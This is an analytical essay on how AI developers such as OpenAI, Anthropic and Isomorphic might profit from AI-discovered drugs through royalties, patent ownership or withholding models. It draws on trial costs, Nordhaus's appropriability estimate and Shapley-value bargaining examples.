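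In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as AI moves into drug discovery and other research, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." IP is intellectual property, such as patents. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Friar suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, according to The Information.

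A licence to a drug would normally allow OpenAI to make or sell it, which OpenAI has no means of doing. Friar probably meant a royalty. On OpenAI's podcast, she talked about the company receiving a share of the sales of drugs its AI had helped develop.

Many users took Friar's remarks to mean that OpenAI would claim part of anything they discovered. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that she had been referring to large organisations that had shown interest in such partnerships. In The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he adds, "that's not something we're doing today", and says any future arrangement would be a bespoke agreement with a company and would not affect individuals.

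Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a Cisco conference on 3 February that AI research at the frontier of science would need so much capital that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor in some projects. According to UNN's *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties* (2026), OpenAI could subsidise a drug company's use of its models and collect royalties later. Altman also said that OpenAI was not doing this yet and that ordinary customers would keep what they discovered.

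OpenAI does not appear to have announced a royalty deal since then. Its April partnership with Novo Nordisk was an obvious candidate, but neither company answered when The Daily Upside asked whether it included a royalty (*OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*). A private contract between them could contain an undisclosed royalty, but the service terms that OpenAI updated in November 2026 do not include one.

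A developer that takes a royalty supplies computing power and perhaps staff, then waits about ten years to find out whether it will be paid. Most drug candidates fail, so the developer would need stakes in many of them. The drug maker would usually keep the patent, and so would decide the drug's price and who else may make it. A royalty would make the developer richer if the drug sold well, but the developer would have no say over the drug unless the contract gave it one.

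*Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the proposal to giving the novelist Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book. It argues that the proposal won't work mainly because trials, not discovery, hold drugs back. The Word comparison seems unfair when a model proposes the molecule itself, since Word does not suggest plots. It fits better when a company uses the model to draft documents or search the literature, as many drug makers do.

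Competition between AI developers may be a bigger obstacle. Novo Nordisk already uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. If OpenAI asked for 3% of a drug's sales and Anthropic asked only for a fee, Novo could use Claude for that project instead. OpenAI could insist on the royalty only if its model were clearly better for the job, or if the customer could not afford the fee. So Altman's idea of acting as an investor suits a small biotechnology firm with little cash better than it suits Novo.

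AI drug companies already negotiate payments that depend on success. Inceptive agreed to help Alnylam Pharmaceuticals design a class of drugs that silence genes, in a deal the companies valued at up to $2 billion. GEN reports that only $30 million of that was upfront. The rest depends on later events. Inceptive can ask for such terms partly because it works on Alnylam's particular molecules. A general-purpose developer that only rents out its model has a weaker argument for them.

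Marta Zanchi of the investment firm NINA Capital says that AI start-ups used to try to sell their technology to drug companies, and that this "hasn't really worked very well". Many now offer to develop drugs jointly, and they take a molecule through the early stages before looking for a partner to run the trials. A developer that wants royalties may have to do the same.

### Owning a drug business

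Alphabet has gone further than any other AI developer's owner in acquiring a stake in drugs. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, started Isomorphic Labs with Alphabet. Isomorphic's most valuable asset is probably its design engine, which predicts how a protein changes shape when a molecule attaches to it. The engine can also find "cryptic" pockets, which are attachment sites that are invisible until the right molecule attaches. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, says the company is building an engine for any disease and does not focus on one condition or target.

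Isomorphic designs drugs for its own programmes and for partners. Epstein puts its joint development deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis at more than $3 billion, although such totals usually include payments due only if the drugs succeed. The partner takes the molecule through trials, and Isomorphic keeps a right to royalties. The companies have not disclosed how they divide the patents, and Isomorphic has not published a full list of its own candidates. Isomorphic postponed its goal for starting human trials to the end of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026).

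Alphabet will share any profit from Isomorphic with outside investors, who bought part of the company in a May funding round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Andrii Buvailo, an analyst of AI in biotechnology, suggests that they may have been confident in the technology and wanted to buy before trial results pushed the price up, or that they may have paid for the promise of its computational methods without much regard for clinical proof.

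No drug is known to have come with Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio. Coefficient was about eight months old, and its founders, Samuel Stanton and Nathan Frey, had worked at Genentech's computational drug discovery unit. In *Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, Buntz (2026) calculates that the price, paid in shares, was about 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the time. Anthropic has confirmed the purchase but not the price.

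Coefficient had built a platform that planned drug research and looked for new drug opportunities. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup* suggests that Anthropic mainly wanted its staff. Kauderer-Abrams gave a similar explanation. Anthropic had been teaching Claude chemistry and biology, and he said Coefficient would help plan and manage a drug programme from start to finish.

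Anthropic did acquire drug programmes through a much smaller purchase, when it bought Mithril Medicine in July 2026. The company's only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger, who used Claude to coordinate part-time consultants and 11 outside laboratories. Mithril's programmes, for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, became the first in Anthropic's own pipeline.

The more advanced programme treats a form caused by mutations in a gene called LAMA2, which weaken the connections between muscle fibres and the tissue around them. Tranbarger proposed an antibody that attaches to two different things and bridges them. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones at about six weeks old. The effect is large, but the researchers did not assign the mice at random, and they tested the treated group at least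 four months after the untreated group, with the whole colony having moved in between. Anthropic says human trials could start in late 2028 at the earliest.

Mithril's antibody may not count as an AI-discovered drug. Claude did much of the work of running the company, including reading a 341-page production report on 113 antibody constructs in under eight minutes, but the central idea seems to have been Tranbarger's. If so, he has a strong claim to be an inventor, and Anthropic got its rights in the ordinary way, by buying the company that held them.

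Anthropic has also set up a laboratory near San Francisco, though a spokesperson said it was not specifically for drug discovery. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Anthropic believes running its own programmes for neglected diseases will help it build better tools for the rest of the industry. This would make the programmes worthwhile to Anthropic even if no drug earned a profit.

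Anthropic will not run clinical trials for now, partly because of concerns about competition. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Korea Times, that Anthropic does not compete with companies that make their living selling medicines. Customers may still worry that Anthropic will learn from their projects, even though it keeps their data separate. Anthropic gives up little by not running trials while its own drugs are years from human testing. If the mouse results hold up, it will have to find a partner, sell the rights or run trials itself.

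OpenAI has not announced any drug programmes of its own.

### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer with a model far better than its rivals' might do best not to sell it, because an advantage is worth more when fewer companies share it. For example, a trading firm that can predict a price movement can profit from it, but not if ten firms can predict it, because their competing bids would eliminate the profit.

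An AI developer may earn more by using its model to find drugs than by renting the model to drug makers. Suppose a new model can find a good molecule for a difficult target, and a company with the only such drug would make $10 billion from it. If the developer rents the model to two drug makers, each may find its own molecule. They would then compete on price and make perhaps $6 billion between them. Neither would pay more than $3 billion for the model, so the developer would collect at most $6 billion. If the developer instead used the model itself and kept it from rivals, it could hope for the full $10 billion, less the cost of testing and selling the drug.

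Testing and selling a drug itself would be expensive for an AI developer, which has no trial sites or sales force. It could instead use its model privately, patent the resulting molecule, and license it to one drug maker, which would run the trials. The drug maker would pay for exclusive rights to a molecule it could inspect, and the developer would own the patent. Alternatively, the developer could rent the model to only one drug maker for a given target. Pfizer's deal with Chai Discovery includes a limited form of this exclusivity, early access to Chai's newest antibody model.

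Google DeepMind and Isomorphic have tried something like the private approach. In May 2024 they announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Outside scientists could use it only on a server and only for non-commercial work, while Isomorphic could use it to design drugs for sale. By the end of that year, Chai Discovery and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released models of similar accuracy that companies could use commercially. Isomorphic has since built a newer engine, which it keeps private.

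Competitors tend to catch up, and people who know how a model works can leave. Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, left in July 2026 to start an AI drug company. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that he was in talks to raise $200 million before the company had a name or a product.

A six-month lead in AI is worth about six months of profits to a trading firm, but it can be worth much more to a drug company, because a patent filed during those months lasts 20 years. Competitors who later catch up with an equally good model cannot sell the patented molecule, though they can look for a different molecule for the same target, as "super-fast followers" already do.

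A developer could gain more from a short lead if it can test more molecules before the lead ends. Models now produce designs far faster than laboratories can test them. Divergence Labs got its 35,000 antibody designs in about a month, while another Anthropic partner, BigHat Biosciences, took ten weeks to test about 1,010 variants in its laboratory. A developer with a six-month lead and one laboratory would end up with only a few good patents.

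Others doubt that AI models are the scarce input in drug discovery. Ramy Farid, chief executive of the drug software company Schrödinger, says that everyone has the same algorithms and that anyone who claims an advantage from them is lying. Farid has an interest in making this claim, because Schrödinger sells physics simulations that produce data for AI models. But several drug researchers and investors agree with him that unpublished data is now harder to get than a good model. Eli Lilly values the data behind its shared drug discovery platform at more than $1 billion. A developer working alone would have to generate or buy such data.

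Selling access also brings in money immediately, and from many industries. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, from customers who use its models for programming, office work and much else. A developer that stopped selling access to its leading model and used it only to look for drugs would lose customers to rivals and give up most of its income for a profit that might arrive in the late 2030s.

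This is a good argument against withholding a whole model, but a developer can also withhold just some of a model's capabilities. Anthropic already does this for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, while Mythos went only to approved users, including some in the life sciences. When Claude Science launched, biologists had to use it with the less capable Opus model because Fable had filters meant to stop people from making biological weapons.

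Anthropic said it would widen access for legitimate researchers, and there is no sign that it restricted biology to help its own drug programmes. But the restrictions show that a developer can sell a model to programmers around the world while deciding which biologists get its full abilities. A developer could therefore keep its best drug-finding abilities for itself without giving up its other income.

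If an AI developer kept its best biology model for its own drug programmes, drug makers would be the customers most likely to object. They pay for access now partly because they believe the developer is not a competitor, so they would have a reason to go elsewhere. For this to be worthwhile, the developer would have to expect to earn more from a handful of drugs than from the whole industry's fees.

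### Who holds AI-discovered drugs today

No public register lists every AI-discovered drug with its owner. Companies can keep early molecules secret, and many count "programmes", which may not yet have produced a candidate. The total also depends on how "AI-discovered" is defined. If AI screening were enough, all of Bristol Myers Squibb's small-molecule candidates would qualify.

The table therefore lists known holdings and does not give totals.

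| Holder | Known holdings | Most advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and their affiliates | Anthropic's two muscular dystrophy programmes, if they count as AI-discovered; an undisclosed number at Isomorphic | Anthropic's have reached tests in mice |
| AI drug companies | Insilico's rentosertib; Relay's lirafugratinib, which Elevar sells under licence; more than 40 programmes at Earendil Labs | Lirafugratinib, approved in the United States |
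| Pharmaceutical companies | Takeda's zasocitinib; molecules from deals with AI drug companies | Zasocitinib, awaiting a US decision |
| Chinese organisations | Westlake's Mprosevir; candidates at several AI drug companies | Mprosevir, conditionally approved in China |

Some holders fit more than one row. Insilico, for example, is an AI drug company that does much of its work in China, where it is running rentosertib's phase 3 trial. A strict count of AI-discovered drugs might leave out lirafugratinib and zasocitinib, because AI did only part of the work on them.

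Rights also move after discovery, often towards large pharmaceutical companies. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* (2026) reports that Eli Lilly agreed to pay up to $2.75 billion in an expanded deal under which Insilico's AI will design oral drugs. Sanofi and Pfizer have backed Earendil. Pfizer, Sanofi and AstraZeneca have also signed large deals with Chinese companies that use AI to find drugs.

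AI drug companies seem to hold the most AI-discovered candidates, though nobody has a reliable figure for their share. No AI developer owns any of the four drugs in the table that have reached phase 3 or later. Isomorphic is the developer most likely to change that, since it has the money, the partners and a head start of several years on Anthropic.

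## How much of a drug's value its owner keeps

The company that owns a drug collects only part of what the drug is worth to the world. A patient who would have paid more than the price keeps the difference, and an insurer saves money if the drug keeps people out of hospital. After the patent expires, competitors push the price down towards the cost of manufacture. The share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps as profit is called its appropriability.

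In the best-known estimate of that share, the economist William Nordhaus calculated that US innovators outside farming kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001 (*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, 2004).

### How Nordhaus got 2.2%

Suppose a lamp costs $10 to make and competition keeps its price at $10. Someone then invents a way to make it for $8. Using his model, Nordhaus estimated that the inventor keeps about 7% of the saving in the first year. The price falls to $8.14, so the inventor earns 14 cents on each lamp and the buyer saves $1.86.

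The inventor's fraction then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better lamps appear. Nordhaus assumed that it declines at 20% a year, which fits data on how long owners keep renewing their patents. At that rate, the 7% falls to about 2.6% after five years and less than 1% after ten, while buyers keep benefiting from the cheaper lamp.

To add up gains from different years, Nordhaus discounted future profits by 10% a year and let the economy grow by 3%. Under those assumptions the inventor's share of the total works out as:

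share kept = first-year share × (discount rate − growth) ÷ (discount rate − growth + erosion)

A first-year share of 7% gives 0.07 × 0.07 ÷ 0.27, or 1.8%. The 7% is rounded. Nordhaus made eight main estimates of the first-year share, which average 8.3%, and using that average in the formula gives his 2.2%. His lowest and highest results were 1.3% and 3.3%.

He estimated the first-year share by comparing productivity growth with the income that went to owners of capital. If innovators had kept most of the gains, that income should have risen a lot whenever productivity grew quickly, but it rose only a little.

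This method has important limits. Nordhaus had to assume the erosion rate because he could not estimate it from the same data. Some of the productivity growth in his figures came from foreign inventions, whose profits went abroad. The result is also an average that includes innovations nobody can own, such as better weather forecasts.

Most importantly for drugs, he counted only profits above the normal return on money put into research. A company that spent $2 billion developing a drug and earned an ordinary return on it would count as having captured nothing, even though it would have billions of dollars in sales and control over the price.

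### Why drugs may be an exception

Nordhaus thought that drug companies captured a substantial fraction of the value of new products while their patents lasted, and sometimes afterwards. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his paper, attributes this to strong patents and well-defined products. A drug's price can also hold up until a competing drug arrives or the patent runs out, rather than eroding steadily from the first year.

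If a drug's owner kept half of its value for 12 years and nothing after that, the owner's share of the total value would be about 28%, using Nordhaus's discount and growth rates. That is more than ten times the average share he estimates innovators keep across the economy.

Sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that Gilead Sciences launched in December 2013, is a well-studied example. It cures more than 90% of patients when combined with other drugs, and its US list price was $84,000 for a 12-week course. In 2015, a team led by the health economist Jagpreet Chhatwal estimated that treatments based on sofosbuvir gave the average patient 0.56 more years of healthy life than older treatments did. After savings on later care, they cost about $31,000 more per patient, or $55,400 for each healthy year gained. If a healthy year is worth $100,000, a common US benchmark, the gain was worth $56,000, and a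 little over half of that went to paying for the drug.

Gilead's hepatitis C drugs brought in about $19 billion in 2015, when the company as a whole made about $18 billion in profit. By 2018, sales of those drugs had fallen below $4 billion. Gilead had already cured many of the sickest patients, and AbbVie had launched a competing cure with a list price of $26,400.

The owner's share also depends on how much a year of life is worth. The economists Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated in 2006 that the companies behind HIV drugs had captured only about 5% of the drugs' value. They valued extra years of life at what people seem willing to pay for them, which made the benefits far larger than the companies' profits.

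### What trials cost

A drug's owner pays for trials long before it sells anything, and also pays for the drugs that fail. McKinsey's *Charting the path to patients* puts the industry's cost per launch at $4 billion in 2022 and says it has been growing by 8% a year.

The table breaks trials down by phase. The costs are averages in 2013 dollars, published in 2016 by Joseph DiMasi of Tufts University and two colleagues. The success rates for all drugs come from the FDA, and those for cancer drugs come from *Oncology's PoS Problem* (Chang and Bockman, 2023).

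| Stage | Average cost per drug tested | All drugs that pass | Cancer drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $25 million | About 70% | 49–58% |
| Phase 2 | $59 million | About 33% | 25–33% |
| Phase 3 | $255 million | 25–30% | 36–48% |

If 100 candidates enter phase 1, about 70 go on to phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and six or seven succeed. Testing them all costs about $12.5 billion, or roughly $2 billion for each success. These figures exclude the cost of discovery and the return investors want for waiting.

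Other estimates of drugs' success rates differ somewhat. McKinsey's *Three Ways to Help Cut Clinical Trial Timelines in Half* says that 10% to 12% of drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. Contrary Research's *Formation Bio* reports that 47% to 60% of drugs pass phase 2, much higher than most estimates. Like the others, it identifies failure as the main expense, since nearly 60% of research and development spending goes to drugs that are never sold.

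Trials also use up part of a drug's patent term. McKinsey puts the average time from phase 1 to launch at ten years, whereas Conter and Ion (2025) find an average of about six years from phase 1 to approval, and ten for cancer drugs. If a company files a 20-year patent two years before trials begin, it has 12 years of protection left after six years of trials, or eight after ten years, ignoring the extensions that some countries grant.

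### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus, has the best trial results of any drug that AI helped to find. Takeda reports that about 70% of patients in its two main phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The trials met their main goals and all 44 secondary ones. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same protein, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients. That was more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

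These results are better evidence of the drug's value than of AI's contribution, because Nimbus also relied heavily on physics simulation and the target, TYK2, was already well known.

Rentosertib is a better test of AI, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Its phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. The main measure of lung function was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

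Existing drugs for the disease slow its progress but do not reverse it (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026), so an improvement would be remarkable. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The phase 3 trial will treat patients for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads it, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

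Other AI drug companies have had disappointments. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes how Recursion dropped three drugs to cut costs after a merger. Recursion had also tested a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, which proved safe but showed little sign of working. BenevolentAI left the stock market after a major restructuring.

Lirafugratinib and Mprosevir have won approval, but no regulator has yet approved a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI.

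It will take a long time to find out whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often than others. Ben Liu runs Formation Bio, which buys drugs and puts them through trials. In *Uneven Frontiers*, he considers a company that succeeds in three of five phase 2 trials, when the industry's usual success rate is about 30%. A company with average drugs would do at least that well about one time in six. Liu calculates that a company would need six successes out of ten, or ten out of 20, before luck became an unlikely explanation. A phase 2 trial can take two to four years, so few companies will have that many results soon.

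### Are trials the real bottleneck?

Albergotti thinks trials, not discovery, hold drugs back, and he bases this on how AI-discovered drugs have done so far. AI can produce plenty of candidates, and these have done better than usual in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. But he says they are no more likely to win approval. Trials keep getting more expensive while success rates fall, a trend known as Eroom's law. He thinks AI could make trials somewhat cheaper, but not dramatically.

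Liu notes that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade, while the FDA still approves about 50 new drugs a year. If discovery had been the main obstacle, approvals should have risen too.

The prices buyers pay for experimental drugs also support Liu's claim that trials are where the value is. He says a buyer typically pays tens of millions of dollars upfront for a drug that has not yet reached human trials, but may pay hundreds of millions or even billions after a strong phase 2 result. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for zasocitinib once it had phase 2 results. Liu has an interest in making this claim because his company runs trials, but other companies agreed to these prices.

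A developer that sells a molecule soon after finding it will therefore probably get a small part of the molecule's eventual value. To get a larger part, it would have to pay for trials through phase 2 and accept that most of its candidates will fail.

One reply to Albergotti is that drugs often fail in trials because of a poor choice of target during discovery. A molecule can work as designed and still not help patients if its target has little to do with the disease. If AI chose better targets, more drugs would pass phases 2 and 3.

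Genetic research suggests that the choice of target could matter a lot. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* examined thousands of pairings of a target with a disease, and found that those supported by human genetic studies were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without such support. The study did not test AI, but AI is well suited to finding connections like these in large datasets.

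In the calculation above, trials cost about $2 billion for each success. Doubling the success rates in both phase 2 and phase 3 would cut that to about $700 million, while making discovery free would not reduce it.

Liu doubts this will happen soon. He expects AI to get good at designing molecules first, then at predicting whether they are toxic, and only much later at predicting whether they help patients. A laboratory can find out in days whether a molecule attaches to its target, but learning whether a treatment works takes years. The records needed to train a model are also scattered and incomplete. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will be informative here because, according to Xu, nobody had linked the drug's target to fibrosis before AI did.

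AI may also help to run the trials. McKinsey's *Achieving best-in-class clinical trial delivery* describes using it to choose hospitals, predict how quickly patients will sign up and find suitable patients in medical records. Recruitment is often slow for practical reasons, such as distance. Only about 10% of Americans with schizophrenia could join a trial at the clinic that already treats them, and about a third would have to drive more than an hour to join one. In *Charting the path to patients*, McKinsey says leading companies have saved up to a year by using data to choose countries and trial sites.

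Finishing trials a year sooner is valuable when a drug sells $2 billion a year under patent. But a trial that treats each patient for 52 weeks takes at least that long, however quickly AI recruits patients. Regulators would also want to see many correct predictions before letting a model replace a trial, and checking each one would take years.

Albergotti therefore seems right about the present, and that cheaper molecules alone won't make AI developers rich. His argument would be much weaker if AI proved good at choosing drug targets.

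### Many drugs for one target

Even a drug that passes its trials may have to share its market with other drugs for the same target. If regulators approve zasocitinib, for example, it will compete with Sotyktu.

Liu writes that the number of drugs in development for each target has risen over two decades from two or three to seven or eight, and credits the figures to McKinsey's life sciences practice in 2025. The original source appears to be *Charting the path to patients*, whose text gives only an increase of more than 2.5 times in 20 years, which is consistent with a rise from three to about seven and a half.

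Separate data also support the higher figure. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) counted about 13,600 drug-target pairings at the end of 2024. It reports that 37 targets made up about 2% of all targets, which implies roughly 1,850 targets with an average of just over seven drugs each.

Companies spread their efforts unevenly across targets, which the average doesn't show. Those 37 targets account for about a quarter of all the pairings. GLP-1R, the target of weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy, and EGFR, a cancer target, each have 208 drugs in development. More than four-fifths of targets have fewer than ten.

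Companies pursue the same targets because a drug with a familiar target is less likely to fail. *The clinical trials puzzle* found that only about a quarter of the new drugs that entered trials between 2011 and 2020 had a target nobody had tried before. According to L.E.K. Consulting, the number of new targets entering development fell from about 100 per year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024.

Crowding shortens the first drug's time alone on the market. For three major cancer targets, McKinsey found a gap of 6.3 years between the first and second drugs to launch, 2.4 years between the second and third, and 1.4 years by the fifth. The first drug still tends to do best, achieving what McKinsey's *Accelerating clinical trials to improve biopharma R&D productivity* calls "outsize success", which encourages companies to compete to launch first.

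Companies racing to develop drugs for the same target can also all fail, because they all depend on the same idea being right. Several companies developed drugs for TIGIT, a protein that seemed to help cancers hide from the immune system. The essay *The ballad of TIGIT* describes how Roche was at one point running 12 phase 2 and phase 3 trials, covering about 5,000 patients, partly so that competitors could not get to other types of cancer first. Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman, in *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, report that no TIGIT drug had won approval by November 2025.

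Liu expects AI to make crowding worse, with 20, 30 or even 50 drugs for the most attractive targets, which would make each new molecule worth less. This crowding has not yet raised the total number of drugs in development, which has stayed at just under 23,000 since 2024, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*.

A drug that reaches the market later can still be valuable if it is clearly better. Takeda forecasts peak sales of $3 billion to $6 billion a year for zasocitinib even though its rival Sotyktu reached the market first, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*.

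AI could also lead companies away from crowded targets. L.E.K. Consulting cites an estimate that drug developers have never worked on about 55% of the 4,500 human proteins that drugs might be able to target. A developer that used AI to identify which of these matter in disease would face few competitors at first. It would probably keep a much larger share of its drug's value than one that used AI to produce the 209th drug for GLP-1R.

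### How many drugs would matter to a developer?

AI developers already have large and fast-growing revenues, so a successful drug might not change much for them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. As an illustration, the following calculation estimates how many drugs it would take to bring in $3 billion a year, a tenth of the April figure.

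If each drug sold $2 billion a year, a developer with a 3% royalty would receive $60 million a year from each and would need 50 drugs to make $3 billion a year. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and most of them never come close to $2 billion in annual sales. A developer that owned the drugs and kept 30% of sales after costs would make $600 million a year from each and would need only five.

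Developing five such drugs would take a large number of trials, because most drugs fail. Chang and Bockman estimate that only 0.5% to 0.9% of cancer drugs entering phase 1 reach peak sales of more than $1 billion a year. At those rates, a developer would have to start trials of about 550 to 1,000 drugs to end up with five that sell that much, and more to end up with five that reach $2 billion. The number would be lower for other diseases, because cancer drugs fail more often than most, but no company today has even 550 drugs in development. Roche has the most, with 262.

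A developer with royalties would not pay for these trials, so almost all of its $60 million per drug would be profit. Less of the revenue from selling access to AI is profit, because the developer has to pay for the computers that run the models. A 3% royalty on fifty drugs might therefore add more than a tenth to a developer's profits.

The number of drugs a developer needs also rises with its revenue. When Anthropic's revenue was $9 billion, 15 royalties or two owned drugs would have been enough. If revenue reached $90 billion, the company would need 150 royalties or 15 owned drugs. Drugs take many years to reach the market, so a developer that starts now has to compare their sales with its income in the mid-2030s.

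One exceptional drug could change these sums. Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, brought in about $16 billion in 2024. An owner that kept 30% of that would make nearly $5 billion a year, while a 3% royalty would bring in about $500 million. Owning drugs could therefore add substantially to an AI developer's income, but probably only if the developer paid for trials itself and found one of the few drugs that sell that well.

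## How owning a drug changes a developer's bargaining position

A developer with a 3% royalty needs ten times as many successful drugs to earn as much as one that keeps 30% of sales, so the share it negotiates matters a lot. Drug companies will want most of the profit in return for running the trials and selling the drug. How much they have to give up depends on what each side could do if the talks failed, and owning the patent changes those options.

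### What contracts leave out

The best-known economic theory of why ownership matters starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher that hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to go ahead. If the printer owns it, the printer can refuse, and so can charge more for agreeing.

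Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract has not settled. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrows this to the right to stop others from using an asset. A drug patent fits the narrower definition unusually well, because it gives its owner only the right to exclude others.

Suppose a developer patents a molecule and licenses it to a drug maker for lung disease only, and the trials show that it also reduces scarring in the liver. The developer decides who may develop the liver treatment, whereas the drug maker would decide if it owned the patent and owed the developer only a royalty. Hart and Moore distinguish control of an asset from a claim on its profits, and note that a company can get a claim on profits by contract without owning anything. The royalties that OpenAI has discussed would be such a claim.

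Ownership also affects how much companies are willing to spend before they negotiate. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later the plant needs coal with less ash, which the contract does not require. The mine can demand a high price for it, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. A power company that expects this problem, which economists call hold-up, may build somewhere less convenient or buy the mine first.

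If a drug company starts trials without a licence, it risks hold-up, meaning the patent holder can demand more once the company has paid for the trials. Suppose an approved drug would be worth 160 and the trials cost 60. If the company pays for the trials and then splits the 160 equally with the patent holder, it ends up with 20. If they negotiate first, they can split the 100 left after trial costs, and the company keeps 50. If the trials cost 90 instead, a company without a licence would expect to lose 10, so it would not run them even though the drug would be worth more than the trials cost.

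Grossman and Hart think ownership has drawbacks as well as benefits, because giving one party control takes it away from the other. A developer that will own the patent has more reason to search for molecules, but the drug company then has less reason to make efforts that no contract can specify, such as looking hard for the best dose. Since trials cost much more than discovery, this weaker incentive may be one reason drug companies usually insist on owning the results when they hire an AI company.

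### Dividing a drug worth 100

Hart and Moore use the Shapley value to predict how the parties will divide what they create. A party's Shapley value is the amount it adds to what the group can create when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

If there are n parties, and v(S) is the value that a group S of s parties can create, the formula is:

party's share = sum, over every group S that includes the party, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without the party)]

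The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6, and 0! counts as 1.

Suppose a drug will be worth 100 after trial costs, but someone must discover the molecule and a drug company must run the trials. Developers A and B have equally good models, there is only one drug company, and all three bargain before anyone has found the molecule. The drug company can create the 100 with either developer, but the two developers can't create anything without it.

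The three parties can arrive in six orders. In two of them, the drug company arrives first, and the next developer to arrive makes the drug possible and collects the 100. In the other four, at least one developer is already there when the drug company arrives, so the drug company collects the 100. Averaged over the six orders, the drug company gets 66.7 and each developer gets 16.7.

If developer A has already found and patented the molecule, B has nothing to offer. The drug company and A need each other, and each enters after the other in half of the orderings, so each gets 50. The patent triples A's share. Half of the extra 33.3 comes from B, which now gets nothing, and half comes from the drug company.

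If A has the only model in the world that can find the drug, it gets 50 whether or not it owns the drug, because the drug company needs A's model before the discovery just as much as it would need A's permission afterwards. Hart similarly argues that buying the coal mine would not help the power plant much if nobody could replace the mine's manager, who could still demand an enormous salary for switching to cleaner coal.

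A patent holder does even better if two drug companies compete for the patent. The holder is now the only indispensable party, so it gets 66.7 and each drug company gets 16.7. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Who is bargaining | Each developer, before discovery | Developer that holds the patent | Gain from owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, one drug company | 16.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
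| Three models, one drug company | 8.3 | 50 | 41.7 |
| Two models, two drug companies | 25 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| One model, one drug company | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| One model, two drug companies | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |

Each of the patent holder's shares depends on its power to refuse a licence. If a government issues a compulsory licence that lets the drug company make the drug for a royalty of 5, the holder can no longer stop the company by refusing. The company then has no reason to pay much more than the royalty, so the holder gets about 5.

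The Shapley value probably understates the effect of competition. If A and B offered identical services, they could undercut each other until each earned close to nothing above its costs, instead of 16.7. Owning the patent would then add nearly 50 to A's share. If two drug companies wanted A's patent, they could bid its price up towards 100.

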